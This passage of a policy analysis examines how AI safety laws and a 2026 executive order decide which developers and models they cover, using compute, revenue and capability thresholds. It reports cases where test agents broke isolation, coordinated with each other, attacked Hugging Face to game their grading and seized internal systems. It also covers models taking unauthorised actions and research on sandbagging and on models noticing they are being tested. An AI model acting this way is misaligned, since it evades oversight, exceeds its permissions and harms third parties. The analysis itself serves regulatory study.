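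The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk could also narrow as capabilities spread. SB 53 counts models that give expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons but counts only assistance "that is not publicly available". Once anyone could download an open-weight model that gave the same help, a developer might argue that its own model no longer met the definition. Another clause excludes information that people can get from sources other than AI models, which suggests that the drafters didn't intend the release of one model to exempt others. They could make this clear by adding "from sources other than AI models" to the main definition.

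Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make a model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent. The draft uses California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough".

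Both bills would displace state rules and so change which triggers apply. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks. The federal tiers would then replace California's $500 million test. That would help with lightly funded sellers and big spenders but not with DeepSeek. ARI would let states legislate above the federal floor, so a state could cover smaller developers. ARI also complains that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases "based on unspecified criteria". A company can't tell in advance whether such criteria apply to it.

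### How long a newcomer has

SB 53's heavier duties depend on a company's revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay exempt from them for a long time. Moonshot's annualised revenue tripled to $300 million between early March and July 2026. If it kept tripling every four and a half months through December, its actual sales for the year would still be only about $370 million, because most of the growth would come late. The heavier duties would not apply to Moonshot until January 2028 at the earliest, nearly eighteen months after it released K3.

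The FRONTIER Act would recalculate its 36-month totals on the first day of every month. A company that newly qualified as large would have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor, although no company would have to comply until a year after enactment. A laboratory that began on 1 January with no earlier spending and spent $100 million a month would reach $1 billion at the end of October. It would qualify on 1 November if it also had the revenue and a large enough model, and would have to comply by 30 January, about thirteen months after it began. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it from the start, because it planned to spend $1.2 billion that year.

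Ninety days to comply is short by the standards of the Digital Markets Act, but Moonshot released its last four major models 83 to 99 days apart. A newcomer could therefore release another generation of models after it qualifies and before it has to comply. That gap matters for the security of model weights, because a single successful theft is enough to expose them.

The long window works better when a company declines. A developer that stopped spending could remain in the FRONTIER Act's large tier for up to three years, while it still had its dangerous models. Under SB 53, one year with revenue below $500 million would end the duty to maintain a framework, even if the company still had such models.

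### Who can move the lines

Every fixed threshold will need changing, and the laws differ in who can do it and in which direction.

| Law or proposal | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Either | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | The legislature, on advice from a new office in the financial regulator | Either | Yearly reports from 2028 |
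| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, on advice from the emergency management agency | Either | Yearly reports from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Either | When necessary |
| South Korea | The government, by decree | Either | None fixed |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| ARI's blueprint | The federal regulator | Either | A fixed cycle |

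An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Under the slower process that remains, the Department of Technology will advise and the legislature will decide, so a proposal in January 2027 could take a year or more to become binding. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still counts which companies to cover among the main choices in carrying out the law. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeated California's finding that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

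The EU's method suits a change of leader best. The Commission can amend the compute threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can lower the threshold if efficient newcomers start to fall below it, or raise it if too many unremarkable models exceed it.

The FRONTIER Act's method of updating its thresholds is the least suited to algorithmic progress. The bill tells the Under Secretary to choose compute, revenue and spending thresholds that cover the developers who pose catastrophic risks, taking algorithmic progress into account. Such progress is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. An official who followed the instruction might conclude that the right compute threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations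 and have no power to set it.

Letting officials raise a threshold but not lower it protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. It also lets officials adjust for inflation and the growing number of large training runs. These are fair reasons to limit how far officials can lower a threshold, perhaps to no less than a tenth of the original, but not to ban lowering it entirely. Congress could lower the threshold itself, but the past year gives little reason to expect it to act quickly.

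ARI accepts that compute will become a worse proxy for capability. It wants the regulator to adjust the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a workable capability-based definition, with technical help from CAISI. Until then, its proposal would miss the same developers as the others that start at 10^26, except that it would cover companies that spend heavily on training but earn little.

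### How many models will cross

Forecasters expect fixed compute thresholds to cover many more models soon. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated in 2025 that 165 models would pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 would pass 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI later projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those projections gives about 57 in 2028, which is below Kumar and Manning's central estimate but within their range.

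These are counts of models, but most regulatory work depends on the number of companies. If ten companies made all 81 models, a state would read ten safety frameworks and auditors would make ten visits a year, though the developers would also publish dozens of short reports. The EU would have more work, because its strictest duties attach to each model above 10^25 and any developer that thinks its model has fallen behind can try to rebut the presumption.

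Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold of the kind Heim and Koessler mention, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. It would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. With Grok 4 as the largest run, however, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations, and K3 used less than a third of that on the crude estimate above.

### Exemptions, audits and the cost of entry

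Legislators added revenue thresholds mainly to protect startups. SB 53's first threshold, set at $100 million in July 2025, was meant to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly. Two months later, legislators raised the figure and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic supported the final bill, while several trade groups opposed it or asked for more changes.

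An exempt company takes on the obligations when it outgrows the exemption. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions critics who fear a "regulatory cliff" at the thresholds. The cliff at $500 million in revenue is probably harmless, because SB 53's fines stop at $1 million per violation and a company would have little reason to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework.

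Companies could avoid the compute threshold much more easily. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, training with 10% less compute would raise a model's error by only about 1.6% (0.9^−0.15 ≈ 1.016). A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would avoid every duty in the three state laws with almost no loss in its model's ability. A company trying to lead couldn't do this for long, because its next model would need to be bigger, but one content to stay a few months behind could do it for years.

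Audits increase the jump in compliance costs at the threshold. People who worry about competition see them as a cost of entering the frontier tier that established companies can easily afford because they already have safety teams and lawyers. Suppose the auditor and the staff who prepare for the visit cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company just over the Illinois threshold. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier might average $17 million a year in revenue, so it would spend about 30%.

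For that second company, the $5 million should be compared with AI spending rather than revenue. To be in the tier, the company must also spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and $5 million is 1.5% of that. Investors who finance such a budget are unlikely to refuse because of the audit. The cost could matter more for a company that trains one large model cheaply, but both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint would exempt it from audits through their spending tests. Illinois would exempt it only if its revenue stayed low.

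Delay may burden a young laboratory more than fees do, because the few people who understand its models well enough to explain them to an auditor are also building the next one. New York's registration duty also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs.

Making audits cheap would weaken them. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators register without a licence and take payment from the laboratories they check, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess very large developers, which should help, but it would leave yearly audits of developers in the large tier to unlicensed firms with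 relevant experience. Nobody yet knows what compulsory audits will cost, because the first ones, in Illinois, don't begin until 2028.

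## Tests of whether capability can be measured well enough to trigger a duty

State legislators and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors count operations and dollars partly because anyone with the right records can add them up. Measuring what a model can do requires a test, and competent testers can disagree about the result. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 nevertheless uses a test score as its trigger, so it is a good case for examining whether the scores are reliable enough.

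### How a score becomes a status

The order is about hacking. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. An early draft would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and the final version asks for up to 30. The law firm Ropes & Gray and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, describe the procedure:

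1. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) write a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide which score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order gave them 60 days.
2. A developer that thinks a model might qualify can ask the government to find out, even while the model is still in development.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
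4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who use the model before its wider release.

A developer can decline to ask for the test, and can refuse access if its model qualifies. Levi and colleagues see no penalty for staying out, but they warn that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner itself. Ropes & Gray notes that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify.

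Under the companies' own frameworks, a single developer, such as Anthropic, sets the capability threshold, tests its model, interprets the results and applies the safeguards it chose earlier. Outsiders can at least read what the threshold is.

### What has decided releases so far

Officials intervened in several releases before the order's benchmark was due on 1 August.

| 2026 | Decision | Reported reason |
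|---|---|---|
| Spring | The White House opposes giving Claude Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations | National security, and whether Anthropic had enough computing power |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security, and a disputed way round the safeguards |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request | Cybersecurity, with no test result made public |
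| 26 June | The administration lets a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 | Defence of important networks |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for broad release | No test result made public |

*US to evaluate upcoming models* describes the spring dispute. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the disputed flaw and notes that the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes the two restricted releases of 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) shows that officials approached OpenAI before they had a framework for testing new models. None of the reported reasons was that a model had scored above a known threshold. thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected approvals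 to depend for the time being on what officials considered "Mythos-level".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse, although the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that another government might have acted similarly over Mythos. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But the same CNBC story, summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for their partner lists.

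OpenAI said in June that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default. After the July clearance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The June and July record therefore partly supports ARI's complaint that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. It shows that the criteria were unspecified, but "regularly" is harder to establish from restrictions on two companies, one of which lasted twelve days.

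### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished their voluntary framework on time, and officials briefed companies on it on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. Any model with a high enough hacking score could qualify under the order, whereas the framework, as Axios' sources described it, also requires the model to be among the best and its developer to keep the weights private.

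The framework would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, however well it hacked, because Moonshot published its weights. For the same reason, it would not cover Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks five months after Mythos Preview. If the NSA had set a fixed threshold at Mythos Preview's ability and applied it to every developer, an open-weight Chinese model would have reached it by the autumn.

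The exclusion is reasonable in some respects, since officials can't usefully ask for 30 days' early access to a model that people have already downloaded, and Beijing companies were unlikely to volunteer. But it also covers an American developer that plans to publish its weights, the one case in which a review before release could still stop copies from spreading. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Others thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles.

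The government hasn't published the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company outside the briefing would struggle to decide whether to opt in. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from left and right wanted it published. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials withheld key documents from the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they had reached with the group that month after a records lawsuit. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear by mid-October what the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American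 models, leaving one fewer independent tester.

The secrecy of the threshold matters most after the leading developer changes. OpenAI and Anthropic have been through the process and can guess where the threshold is, but a new American leader would have to submit a model to find out.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has published detailed comparisons of Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The widest gap was in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely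 as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted for them to encounter.

A capability trigger would have treated DeepSeek's models as the lesser concern because they scored lower. But a weaker model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on or off. If the safeguards are on, a closed model may fall below the threshold because its developer protects it well, which seems fair. For an open-weight model, regulators should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

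The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 showed that officials can assess a foreign newcomer's model without the developer's consent.

Published results now cover the Chinese models better than the American ones. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials reportedly told a Commerce Department body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The K3 results came out after that. So the public knows a fair amount about the models that the August framework leaves out, and may learn less about the ones it covers.

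### Why one model can get several scores

Chance alone can move a model's score across a threshold. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. Using more tasks helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least half of 70 tasks, the number of short hacking tasks that Britain's AISI used. A model that would solve 55% of them in the long run would fall below the threshold about one time in six. With 280 tasks, it would still fall below about one time in 25.

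General indexes are no more precise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Grok 4 spanned more than six months of progress at the usual pace of the best models. That is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best models.

The tester's skill matters at least as much. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 95% on a set of high-school-level hacking exercises where earlier teams had scored 29% and 72%. The improvement came partly from newer models and partly from giving the model ordinary tools, better prompts and several attempts at each exercise. A regulator who had relied on the method that scored 29% would have badly underestimated what people could soon get such models to do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the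 add-on techniques it studied improved results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

Running a model with more computing has a similar effect. If K3's chance of completing the network attack is one in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries seven times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. With 22 attempts, the chance is 90%. A threshold of success in half of attempts could therefore exempt a model that is quite reliable for an attacker who can try many times. A usable legal test would have to specify the number of attempts and how much computing each one gets.

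Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models both test transcripts and real ones. The best model rated a test as more test-like than a real transcript 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, found that widely used models could, when asked, lower their scores on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. Neither result shows that a model has hidden an ability from a regulator. Together, though, they make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. A model can fail a test for many reasons, but it can hardly break into a system by accident.

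Benchmarks also can't show which of the best models is stronger once those models solve nearly every task. A trigger that depends on distance from the leader then stops working until somebody writes harder tasks. A fixed threshold is less affected, because officials only need to know whether a model is above it. The problem with a fixed threshold is that almost every new model will eventually exceed it.

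### The price of a test

Automated testing is cheap by the standards of AI development. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Long hacking exercises cost much more per run, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model cost more still, because testers must recruit and pay participants.

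Secure facilities and time are the more awkward requirements. To measure what a model can do, testers often have to switch off its safeguards. AISI did this in July 2026 and gave the models internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. AISI is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring. Classified tests also require cleared staff, whom a large developer can hire more easily than a young one can.

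A 30-day review would take up more than half of the roughly seven weeks that a model typically spends in first place. Developers will want to shorten the review, and testers with less time will usually find less.

### Mythos Preview: a restriction based on a measured ability

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave it to about 50 organisations for defensive use and said the model had found thousands of flaws. No law required these steps, which were close to what the June order later requested, including the group of trusted partners.

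Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), concluded that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting flaws, that is, turning known weaknesses into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A large number of discoveries doesn't show a gain by itself, because an older model given the same time and money might have found many of the same flaws.

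Anthropic's decision looks sound, though Mythos's ability to exploit flaws supports it better than its ability to find them. This difference matters for a legal trigger because a benchmark that mainly tested finding flaws might have left Mythos below the threshold, while one that tested exploitation would have put it well above. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check which ability it emphasises.

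Mythos was ahead of the trend, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities by 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A restriction on Mythos alone would have left a model with the same capabilities uncovered after about a month. OpenAI chose to restrict access to a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, which GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists among the models that went only to selected organisations in early 2026. A less scrupulous developer, or one that needed customers more, might not have done the same.

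### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a score that the developer lowered

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the data it used to train K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. K3.1 Pro's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its gain over its predecessor.

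One encouraging sign is that Moonshot gave up some performance to limit misuse, although the American framework didn't apply to it. Revenue thresholds and voluntary commitments miss newcomers of this kind. A capability trigger would give other newcomers a reason to limit misuse too, because a company that reduced its model's dangerous capabilities enough would escape the duty. A compute trigger would not, since removing dangerous material hardly changes the number of operations used in training.

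The same episode shows how a developer could use training to keep a model below a legal threshold. If a rule had covered models scoring 85% or more, Moonshot's data removal would have exempted K3.1 Pro, even though the model remained far better at hacking than anything Moonshot had released before. A less scrupulous company might remove only material that resembled the official test, which would lower the score without much reducing the danger. Secret tests make this harder, which is the best argument for keeping the NSA's questions classified.

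Publishing the weights also lets anyone with suitable data and enough computers try to train the missing knowledge back in. The model is so large that few amateurs could manage this, but a state-backed group probably could. To find out how dangerous the published model is, officials should test it again after some retraining on hacking material. If the score returns to about 90% within a few days' work, they should treat the model as if Moonshot had never removed the data.

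### Weighing the trigger and repairing it

A good capability test identifies dangerous models from any developer, regardless of the company's revenue or how it trained them. It also exempts harmless models, so a very large model with no unusual skill in attacking computer systems would avoid duties that a trigger based on training compute would impose.

However, the test result arrives late. The order lets developers ask about unfinished models, but officials reportedly encouraged companies in August to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Testing later versions gives more accurate results, though by then a thief could already have taken the weights, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to the model only during the 30-day review. A compute filter of the kind Heim and Koessler propose could impose security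 duties from the start of training, and a developer could test at intervals during training against a warning threshold set below the one that triggers the duty.

The result also depends on who does the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. It also recommends that the government's standards institute, NIST, publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court when the government restricts a model.

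These proposals would make errors easier to catch, but testing each model would take longer. They would work better if the government also published the kind of ability it was testing, the score that would trigger the duty and the effort its testers put in, while keeping the questions secret. A new leader could then estimate where it stood before it submitted anything. The threshold also needs regular revision, and LawAI recommended to California that a capable body keep updating which models a policy covers.

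Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers will avoid testing, and that problem needs a different fix. Lawmakers could put the burden of proof on the developer when results are ambiguous or missing. Anthropic took this approach voluntarily in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold. A law with this rule would treat an untested model as dangerous, so developers would have less reason to avoid testing.

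Such a default suits some duties better than others. A developer loses a little staff time if a noisy test wrongly makes it report its accidents, but it may lose its place in the market if the test wrongly stops a release. It therefore makes sense to attach light duties to rough measurements and require much stronger evidence before a ban. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in 2026, fits this pattern because it uses a capability threshold to decide which models it covers. *The Once and Future Fable 5* calls that approach tricky but "in theory great".

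Foreign developers remain the hardest to reach before release. Ropes & Gray expects that sending a model to an American intelligence agency would raise security concerns in a developer's home country. A Chinese company would have an obvious reason to refuse, and a French one might hesitate. Foreign developers would find a civilian agency or an allied institute easier to accept. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has argued for civilian control for a different reason, that the public could then question it. If a developer refuses every tester, officials can measure the model only after it comes out, but hospitals and power companies can still use a high score to decide what to prepare for.

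## Incident and enforcement records

Incidents show what happened when somebody used a model, whereas tests estimate what one could do. Some harm comes from a company's careless operations, which call for duties on whoever runs the laboratory. Other harm comes from an ability that anyone with the model would have. Once that ability has spread, it calls for duties that follow the model, or for defences that work against anyone who has it.

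### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

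The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it thought they were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked.

Most of what went wrong looks like a problem with OpenAI's conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Testers who remove safeguards need a secure place to run the model and someone monitoring it. A more careful laboratory running the same models would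 probably have contained the attack within the test.

Capability mattered too, since a model that couldn't break into another company's servers would have done little harm however badly OpenAI supervised it. But a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do such harm when its developer runs tens of thousands of copies. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, which would be enough at that scale, so a laboratory some months behind the frontier could have a similar accident. Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't develop frontier models, had a smaller accident that same month, when models it was testing acted against real organisations.

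Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their systems got into other organisations' computers, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. This weakness is common enough that the next leader will probably share it. A duty to contain and supervise tests should therefore apply to any laboratory whose models can do this kind of damage. A spending test would cover today's leaders, but a trigger based on capability might be needed to cover a newcomer that spends less.

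### Misuse of models that anyone can download

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands that came back. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through a service run by Hugging Face, an American company, which was therefore running the model for people who were probably Russian spies, presumably without knowing it.

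Image models have a longer record. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported in October 2023 that offenders were using freely downloadable software to make such images on their own computers. Software run this way has no user account that a provider could close.

Rules about a developer's internal operations would not have prevented either case. Nor would a capability trigger set at the level needed to cause a catastrophe, because both cases involved models far weaker than those at the frontier. The harm came from cheap, ordinary tools, and ordinary criminal law covers it. These cases are therefore poor evidence about what people will do with GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own and became available only in the autumn of 2026.

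People misuse closed models too, but the developer can respond. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the activity, banned the accounts and warned the targets. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic would not have seen the activity.

### Stolen weights and copied abilities

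The two best-documented leaks of model weights came from people with permission to have them, and neither model was at the frontier. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. A few months later Meta itself published the weights of its next Llama. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

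A theft from a leading developer would be more serious, and California's complaint describes conditions that could allow one. It alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems, the kind of access someone would want in order to copy unreleased weights. To guard against theft, regulators have to impose the duty in advance on the company that has the weights.

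Distillation depends on the conduct of both the developer and the company copying its model. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including about 3.4 million collected by Moonshot. Anthropic could have made that harder by checking its customers more strictly, and it has since strengthened its defences. Once the copying is done, the company that did it has the capability, and American obligations may not apply to that company.

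### A small and selective record

The record consists of a handful of cases, which have come to light unevenly. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the two counts use the same definition, the public knew of about a third. The state says OpenAI still hasn't given it details of every incident the company knows about.

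Outside investigators work under limits that the company sets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises, and it shared about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' work. But it restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, excluded its own response from the inquiry, and could remove non-public information from what they published. METR says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its drafting choices. Its findings still look credible, but nobody outside OpenAI has had the same opportunity to establish what the company's managers knew and when.

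Incident records probably undercount misuse of open-weight models even more, because the developer never sees it. A victim or a security company has to find the traces, and may misread them. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-driven ransomware, which used an open-weight model from OpenAI, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

Incident and enforcement records can't show whether leading firms' operations or published weights have caused more harm. They do show that developers can cause harm before they release anything, and a duty that starts on release day would not cover that harm.

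### Suing a developer at home

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that many people share. Neither law has a computing power or revenue threshold that can go out of date. A company founded next year will be subject to both once it does business in the state.

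The outcome of a suit applies to fewer firms than the law behind it. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control once for each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. That is trivial for a company with revenue of about $13 billion, but the court could instead count every customer OpenAI had misled, which would make the penalty much larger. The order to change its practices would matter more, but it would bind only OpenAI, as IBM's decree bound only IBM. The suit would affect a new leading developer only as a precedent.

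An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that its chatbot had allegedly done to users. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wanted answers about the break-in.

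Four days before Bonta sued, a group of non-profits had brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. All five defendants are American, and even a complete victory would apply only to them, not to Moonshot or Z.ai. The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. If that is right, suing after a catastrophe couldn't compensate the victims, so duties have to apply beforehand.

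The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has similarly general powers. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation became public a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). If the investigation ends in a settlement, that too will bind the companies that sign it. FTC orders usually last twenty years, a very long time in this industry.

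### What SB 53 did

California's AI safety law, SB 53, played little part in the response to the break-in. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, which mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

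SB 53 applied in this case because OpenAI counts as a large frontier developer, but the law's definition of a reportable incident failed. Changing which companies the law covers would have made no difference here, whereas rewriting the definition would help with all of them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who opposed the stricter bill that came before SB 53, have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

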